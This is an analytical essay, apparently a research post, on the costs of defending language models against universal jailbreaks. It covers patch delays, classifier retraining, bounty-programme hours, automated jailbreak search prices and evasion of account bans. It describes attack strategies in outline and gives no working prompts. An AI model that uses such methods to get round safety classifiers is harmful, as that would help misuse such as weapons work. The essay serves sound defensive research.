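Suppose that people who are able and willing to use a jailbreak for a serious attack come looking for one at random, on average once every 200 days. The chance that at least one of them arrives during a delay of *T* days is

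1 − e^(−*T*/200).

The chance per jailbreak is about 3% with a six-day patching delay and 0.5% with a one-day delay. Each new jailbreak adds to the risk, so with 20 separate jailbreaks a year, the annual chance would be about 45% with six-day delays and 10% with one-day delays. Faster patching helps a great deal, but a developer who considers even 10% unacceptable would need safeguards that stop most new jailbreaks the first time they are used.

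Anthropic argues that the most likely route to a weapon involves dozens of questions spread over weeks or months. It expects an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 37 to 73 days a year. These gaps would be of limited use to someone who has to keep returning with new problems from the laboratory, but someone could also ask dozens of questions in an afternoon. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model, and it left such threats out of its main analysis.

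In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how long a developer can acceptably take to respond to a new attack. They simulated people starting dangerous projects at different times, then assumed that a universal jailbreak suddenly made all of a hypothetical developer's safeguards useless. In the simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit. A developer who could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore have time to spare.

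The three-month figure depends on example numbers, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary. Their simulation counts only projects that last more than two weeks, and it assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to start projects. They say a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem.

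### Published response times

Retraining is only a small part of the delay in responding to a new attack. Anthropic needs 30 to 40 minutes to make a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, but deploying it can take days.

At Sangfor, a complete update takes 16 hours, or 24 if the new version needs a second round of training. People spend about two hours confirming the threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Generating roughly 4,000 training samples then takes five hours, checking them takes three, and training takes six. Doing this by hand used to take the company's staff 40 to 90 hours per threat.

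OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports an even faster fix. CAISI, a US government testing centre, found flaws that let it take control of the computer ChatGPT Agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. However, the attack relied partly on conventional software flaws, so the quick fix is weak evidence of how quickly the company can retrain a classifier.

| Developer | What the time covers | Time |
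|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training and evaluating a new classifier | About 1.5 to 2.7 hours |
| Anthropic | Adjusting classifiers to fix a vulnerability | Often 1 to 10 days |
| Anthropic | Developing a new kind of defence | Weeks to months |
| Sangfor | Confirming a threat and producing a new version | 16 to 24 hours |
| OpenAI | Fixing reported flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Within one business day |

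None of these times includes the period before anyone noticed the attack, which may well be the longest part.

A developer can also withdraw the model while it works on a fix. Claude Fable 5 was offline from 12 June to 1 July 2026, although Anthropic didn't choose this as a security measure. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government imposed export controls after Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The length of the 19-day outage therefore depended on the government's decision at least as much as on the time needed for a repair.

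Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had identified, so the jailbreak probably gave attackers little extra help. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead, so false positives disrupt users less. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock.

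### Results on newer systems

Anthropic's 2025 report is the most direct follow-up. The company split about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming into two halves by date. It generated variants of the prompts in the first half, retrained a classifier on them, and tested it on the second half. The success rate of attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This is better evidence than the altered versions in the 2024 experiment, because people wrote the later attacks while trying to defeat a real system. But the classifier learned from thousands of prompts instead of one per family, and the same red-teamers may have contributed to both halves. They were also attacking the old classifier, so they could not adapt to the new one.

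Sangfor's results on a live product support the method. Its automated system usually started from a few dozen examples and handled all but one of the 15 new threats. For three attack styles, Ming and colleagues also tested the final version on attacks reproduced from other researchers' papers, where it had F1 scores between 92% and 97%. The threat the system couldn't handle was an attack in a language with little available text. The models that wrote the training examples were weak in that language, so their variants were poor, and the quantity couldn't make up for that. The generator's ability evidently matters more for attacks it can barely interpret.

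Testing by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) better shows what happens when attackers respond. From May to August 2025, its staff attacked OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the staff attacked again. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI retrained classifiers in response to some, but others exposed faults in the product's settings or policy enforcement that new training data would not fix. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for these tests, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost access before finding one.

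The advantage didn't last across new models and subjects. The Decoder reported that UK AISI later needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The institute then found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the specific attacks reported to it.

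Retraining on variants has continued to work well against attacks that resemble the reported ones. There is much weaker evidence that it can keep up with skilled attackers who respond to each patch. Some attacks also require more than retraining. After attackers found weaknesses in Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers, the company replaced them with one that reads the whole exchange. A developer can't count on finishing a redesign like this within days.

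## Whether labelling costs grow faster than attackers' costs

Developers may not be able to keep patching classifiers forever. A language model can reword an attack thousands of times for a few dollars, and if a developer has to label every new version, labelling will soon cost far more than attacking.

Developers may already spend more on defence than attackers spend on attacks, but a large company can afford that. The argument is worrying only if each extra dollar an attacker spends forces the developer to spend more than a dollar on labels. That depends mostly on whether the attacker's extra dollar buys another variant of a known attack or a new attack family, because the two affect the developer's costs very differently.

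### A model of the two budgets

Suppose an attacker pays *d* to discover an attack family and *a* to produce each of *v* variants. The attacker's total cost is

*d* + *v* · *a*.

The developer pays ℓ for each label and *t* to confirm the attack, retrain the classifier, test it and release it. If the classifier learns nothing from one variant about the next, every variant needs a label, and the developer pays

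*v* · ℓ + *t*.

If *k* labels are enough for the classifier to recognise the whole family, the developer pays only

*k* · ℓ + *t*.

This example assumes that discovery takes 30 hours at $100 an hour, or $3,000, and that each variant costs one cent. A label costs $0.50, the price at the example service. The example also assumes that 30 labels cover a family, about the number of examples Sangfor collects, and that the rest of the response costs $2,000.

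| Variants in the family | Attacker pays | Developer pays if every variant needs a label | Developer pays if 30 labels cover the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3,001 | $2,050 | $2,015 |
| 10,000 | $3,100 | $7,000 | $2,015 |
| 1,000,000 | $13,000 | $502,000 | $2,015 |

Labelling costs grow faster than the attacker's costs if every variant needs a label. Each extra dollar buys the attacker 100 variants, which the developer must spend $50 to label, and the developer's total cost overtakes the attacker's at about 2,000 variants. But if 30 labels cover the whole family of variants, more variants don't add to the developer's labelling costs.

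New families are different because both sides have to pay for each one. Ten families cost each side ten times as much as one, so the ratio between the two budgets doesn't depend on the number of families. It changes only if one side's cost per family changes, for example because automation makes discovery cheaper.

These totals leave out the harm done before a patch, which would swamp everything else if a single success led to a disaster.

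### How many labels a family needs

With 10,000 variants, the developer in this example could buy 2,200 ordinary labels per family, but only 18 expert judgements at $58 each, before spending more than the attacker.

The evidence on rapid response suggests that even 18 may be enough for many families. Peng and colleagues stopped nearly all new attacks from the families they had seen, using one real example from each, and Sangfor usually needed only a few dozen. The cheap case in the table is therefore much closer to the truth than the expensive one for attacks that stay close to a reported example.

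The weak point is that the model defines a family as whatever one patch covers. Attackers can see when a patch has stopped them. Suppose an attacker can find an altered version that escapes the patch for $300, a tenth of the original cost, and then spends another $100 on 10,000 variants. The developer has to spend $2,015 again. After ten such rounds, the attacker has spent $7,100 in total and the developer $22,165. Each further dollar the attacker spends costs the developer about $5, even though the classifier generalises well every time.

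But labels account for only $15 of each $2,015. Most of the money goes on confirming the attack, testing the new version and releasing it, so free labels would hardly change the result. With ordinary labels, the comparison depends mainly on whether discovering an attack costs more than responding to it.

### Red-teaming hours and payments

Anthropic's first reward programme gives one estimate of the effort needed to discover attacks. The company invited 405 of 800 applicants, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that the 183 who were active spent 4,720 hours attacking the prototype classifiers (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They warn that this may be too high because it relies partly on participants' own reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about hours worked. That is about $20 an hour, far less than skilled people usually earn, so the payments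 are a poor measure of what the attacks cost to develop.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. If every hour were equally likely to produce one, the rule of three would put the average effort at no less than 1,570 hours, or at least $157,000 at $100 an hour. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this estimate applies to a system that no company would offer to the public.

One report at first seemed to answer every question because a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Attackers look for the easiest way in, which may be a fault that more labels would not fix.

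A public test of Anthropic's classifiers in February 2025 took about 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages, according to The Decoder. The UK AI Security Institute counts one fully successful attack by people in that time. Because there was only one, the average effort per success could plausibly be anywhere from about 660 hours to many times 3,700.

The successor's tests offer a better comparison because they cover four systems. Cunningham and colleagues count a weakness as serious if an attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table adds 95% intervals, which assume red-teamers find weaknesses independently and at a steady rate.

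| System | Guarded model | Serious weaknesses | Queries | Weaknesses per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

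The rate fell by almost three quarters from the first system to the last, but the intervals for the two systems overlap widely. If the two were equally weak, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the final system about 15% of the time. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave participants sample questions and the checklists used for grading. The higher reward and extra help should have made weaknesses easier to find, which counts in the final system's favour, but the new questions could have made the task easier or harder.

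Cunningham and colleagues also report how long the attacks took to develop, but the averages cover different sets of attacks:

- 27 hours for the four attacks on the first system that answered all eight questions
- 100 hours for the one attack on the exchange classifier that did so
- 33 hours for all five serious weaknesses in the two-stage system
- 30 hours for the only serious weakness in the final system

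These are the hours that successful red-teamers reported, and they exclude the time of everyone who failed. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours in total on the final system and found one serious weakness. The person who found it might value the work at $3,000, but somebody hiring red-teamers without knowing who would succeed should expect to pay for closer to 1,736 hours, or $174,000. A government agency with its own specialists may face costs near $3,000, while most would-be attackers would probably never succeed.

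Reward programmes can also miss what the best attackers can do. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although no participant had found one. Cunningham and colleagues report that finding them took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Expert hours on successive models

The time specialists needed to break the best-defended systems rose sharply between 2024 and 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system in 10 minutes. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. At $100 an hour, the expert's time would cost less than $20 for the earlier system and more than $700 for the later one.

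The two systems may have come from different companies, and two systems are too few to establish a trend. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and it found little connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. It attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences.

Progress was also uneven across subjects. According to the summary of a talk by the institute's Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have put the most work into biology, and it may be easier to protect because fewer ordinary users need detailed answers about it. In 2026 the institute spent six hours attacking GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, which suggests that protection has since improved in at least one other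 field, though the tests weren't the same.

### The price of an automated search

Automation can make attacks cheaper even while they take people longer. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated what it costs to find a universal jailbreak by automatically trying combinations of known techniques. They worked at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one dangerous field. Their estimate is roughly

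price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate.

To save money, the simulated attacker first tries each candidate attack on eight requests. It runs the full test of about 100 requests only if at least half of those succeed. The calculation also discounts working attacks that are nearly identical.

In the July 2026 results, the researchers spent an average of $58 per universal jailbreak found by random search on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two models, they estimate with 95% confidence that an attacker using the same approach would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if one exists.

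The average is the lowest of several reasonable estimates. An attacker who wants one jailbreak for a particular field and stops after finding it would spend $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the field. Without the cheap first test, attacking Gemini would cost up to $6,200. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models.

Expertise also made universal jailbreaks much easier to find. About 6% of 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok in at least one field, compared with 77% of the 500 combinations that one experienced red-teamer chose. For Gemini, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. The red-teamer still found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

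These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says the prices measure how hard an attack is to find and aren't market prices. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which can be more powerful. So $14,200 is a minimum for one approach, and a different one may be cheaper. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that a universal jailbreak did get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

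Even well-defended systems can be attacked for a few hundred dollars. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that an automated attack produced a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries. Doing the same to OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 cost about $210 and 800,000 queries. Both attacks cost about a twentieth of a cent or less per query. Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak of its classifiers would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its reward programme.

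Those figures leave out most of the cost. The institute spent months developing the attack and ran it on accounts exempt from bans. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it. If development cost $200,000, for example, a single attack would cost $200,330, but a thousand attacks would cost $530 each. The institute withheld some details to stop others from running the attack at that lower cost.

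The next table shows the model with these discovery costs added. The attacker again spends $100 on 10,000 variants, and the developer spends $2,015, including $15 for labels.

| Assumed discovery cost | Basis | Developer's spending per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $58 | Random search on Grok 4.5 | $12.75 |
| $330 | Automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers, without development | $4.69 |
| $700 | Seven hours of an expert's time | $2.52 |
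| $3,000 | 30 hours reported by a successful red-teamer | $0.65 |
| $14,200 | Minimum for random search on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.14 |
| $173,600 | All the hours spent on Anthropic's final system | $0.01 |

Discovery costs vary by a factor of 3,000, which is more than enough to change whether the developer or the attacker spends more. The developer's $2,000 is also a guess, and a large company that needs several teams to approve a release might spend ten times as much. None of these figures supports the claim that labels are the main problem. In the first three rows, the developer spends more than the attacker because attacks are cheap to find and fixes are expensive to release.

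### Theoretical limits on data and computing

Some theoretical results suggest that defenders have a deeper disadvantage. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that training a classifier to resist an attacker can take far more labelled cases than training it to be accurate on ordinary inputs. In their main example, each case is a long list of numbers, and the two classes form separate clouds. A single labelled case can be enough to train an accurate classifier. But if an attacker may shift every number slightly, the number of cases needed grows roughly with the square root of the list's length, whatever the training method. Training on lists of 10,000 numbers would then take about ten times as many cases as training on lists of 100.

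The theorem concerns the number of examples needed, but people don't have to label all of them. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) proved that, in the same setting, a classifier trained on a few labels can label the extra examples itself and still become robust. This resembles the self-training that worked in *JailbreaksOverTime* and has the same weakness, since the classifier's own labels have to be mostly right.

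Neither result applies easily to jailbreaks. Shifting every number slightly reasonably describes tampering with an image, but a jailbreak can replace the whole text. The classifiers in the theorem also start from nothing, while a safety classifier usually starts as a language model that has already learned a great deal. The work gives a reason to expect that resisting attacks needs more data, but a developer can't use it to calculate how many labels to buy.

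Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that some attacks would get past a filter no matter how many labels it had learned from. These attacks use time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for quickly locking a message so that others can open it only after a set amount of computing. A model with enough computing time can open the puzzle and follow the request inside, while a faster filter can't tell that a request is there. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some model, and some source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

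One of the theorem's conditions clearly holds in practice, because filters use much less computing than the models they guard. Anthropic puts the extra computing for its newest classifiers at about 1%. The other conditions are less realistic. The proof constructs a model that solves such puzzles and follows the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They also prove stronger versions in which even much slower filters fail, but these require a company to release a sabotaged model with a built-in key that lets attackers send it hidden requests.

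Their result for output filters applies even to filters with more computing power than the model. Here, the proof also constructs the definition of harm so that harmful and harmless answers look alike to any efficient filter. The result could matter for answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan. It has little bearing on readable instructions for making a weapon, which an expert can recognise.

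Even if such attacks became practical, developers would have some defences that the theorem doesn't cover. The proof about prompts applies to filters that have no access to the model's internals and run for much less time than the model. A probe that reads the model's activations might detect the request once the model had solved the puzzle hiding it, and a misuse monitor that works after the fact could spend as long on the puzzle as the model did. Ball and colleagues don't prove that either would work. The remedy would be more computing or better access to the model, and more labels would not help.

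### Cheaper labels and cheaper attacks

Developers can reply that the models that write attacks can also label them. A short verdict from a model costs less than $0.0005, so labelling a million variants would cost under $500. The developer would then spend about $2,500 while the attacker spent $13,000, even if training on one variant did not help the classifier recognise the next. Each extra dollar the attacker spent on variants would add about five cents to the developer's labelling costs. On price alone, cheap model labels remove the main reason to think that labelling costs must grow faster than attackers' costs.

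The counterargument is that labels from models are cheap only where the models judge correctly. A successful attack is by definition one that at least one classifier got wrong, and a labelling model may well get it wrong for the same reason. The model's labels would then be least reliable on the examples that matter most, and the developer would have to go back to having people label those.

In the FAR.AI tests, Timm and colleagues used language models to judge whether each attack had succeeded, then compared 600 of the verdicts with people's labels. The automatic judge missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology, but wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes. People made mistakes too. When reviewers rechecked the 84 cases on which the judge and the first human label differed, without knowing either verdict, they sided with the judge in 18.

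The same error rate does much less damage to an attacker than to a developer. An attacker whose judge misses 23.6% of successful attacks has to produce about 31% more of them on average before detecting one, so a $330 search might cost $432. A developer whose labelling model misses 23.6% of harmful examples will train the next classifier to allow those examples. The developer would have to pay people to find the mistakes, and may not know where to look.

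Automation does reduce the rest of the developer's costs. Sangfor's system, for example, replaced most of the staff work on each threat. If other companies can do the same, the $2,000 in the model could fall to a few hundred dollars, and the developer would spend less than the attacker in more of the rows above. Automation probably helps developers more than attackers once the developer has a confirmed example, but until then it helps attackers more, because a search program can try hundreds of thousands of prompts and needs only one to work.

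### Bans and the price of each attempt

An attacker who needs hundreds of thousands of queries is easy to notice. The UK AI Security Institute notes that repeated flags on an ordinary account would probably have led to a ban. The cost of replacing banned accounts is

*Q* · φ · *c* / *b*,

where *Q* is the number of queries, φ is the share that the classifier flags, *b* is the number of flags that triggers a ban, and *c* is the price of a new account.

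If the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries used against Anthropic, the company banned an account after 100 flags, and a new account cost $5, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts, costing $16,500. The total cost of the attack would rise from $330 to almost $17,000. If identity checks raised the price of an account to $50, the total would be about $165,000. In the model, this would reverse the answer to whether labelling costs grow faster than attackers' costs, without any extra labels for the content classifier.

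Attackers can reduce every term in that formula. They can look for methods that need fewer queries or trigger fewer flags, or use other people's accounts, as the criminals in Anthropic's September report did with stolen keys. They can also spread the work across so many accounts that none reaches 100 flags, which would defeat a rule applied to each account separately. The UK AI Security Institute therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across batches of traffic. That would catch some of these attackers, but it requires labels for groups of accounts, which are even harder to get than labels for single exchanges.

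Bans also work poorly against someone who already has a working attack, such as a jailbreak copied from elsewhere, because that person may need only a few queries. Bans therefore hinder the discovery of attacks much more than their reuse, and they help most when attackers have to practise on the service they are targeting.

### Whether the answers are worth having

Getting past a classifier may require a prompt so contorted that the model answers badly. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks on Claude Opus 4, using GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of the graduate-level science questions mentioned earlier. The model normally got 74.2% right, but it got 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

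Errors like these add up when a task has many steps. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only part of one. The chance of ten detailed answers in a row is then 0.6%. They call the model illustrative. Real attackers would do better if they could ask again or fill gaps from other sources. The steps also aren't independent, since a jailbreak that works on one question will often work on the next.

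Attackers without training also have a labelling problem, because they need to know which answers are correct, and an expert's judgement costs them as much as it costs a developer. In Anthropic's first programme, red-teamers could usually submit once, learn which answers had passed, and try again. A real attacker would get no such feedback and might act on a confident but wrong answer. Having an expert check 20 answers at $58 each would add $1,160 to the cost of the attack, if the attacker could find an expert willing to help.

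This defence seems to be getting weaker. The two attacks on Opus 4 differed greatly in how much they reduced the model's ability, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that preserve more of it. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the forbidden information it extracted with universal jailbreaks was almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would supply. Timm and colleagues cite research from 2026 which found that the loss of quality disappears as models become more capable. A better model can evidently answer well even when the prompt is awkward, so developers shouldn't count on poor answers to limit the harm from attacks they miss.

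### Several companies and one attacker

The comparison so far has one developer and one attacker. If an attack works on five companies' models, the attacker pays for discovery once, but each company pays for its own response. Under the original assumptions, the attacker spends $3,100 and the companies spend about $10,000 in total. But if ten attackers independently discover the same family of attacks, they spend $31,000 in total, and one patch deals with all ten attackers.

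Attackers can also choose their target. A company that raises its own discovery cost to $14,200 has protected its own model, but someone who will accept any capable model can pay $58 for another. Models that anyone can download are harder to protect, because their users can switch off separate classifiers and the developer can't patch copies that people already have. Davies found such models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. One company's spending on labels therefore does little to raise the minimum an attacker must pay, unless its model can do something dangerous that models cheaper to attack can't.

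Companies could cut their costs by sharing what they learn. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would take reports of jailbreaks, notify every company affected and host shared data for training classifiers. Companies could then split the cost of collecting examples and writing variants of them, although each would still have to test its own system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has already arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share such information.

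Much of this information never reaches the companies that need it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's reward programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks have confidentiality terms that may stop researchers from warning other companies about the same attack. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Both writers have an interest in better reporting channels, since Gleave runs FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks. But if their account is right, some developers are turning away confirmed harmful examples that would cost them almost nothing to collect.
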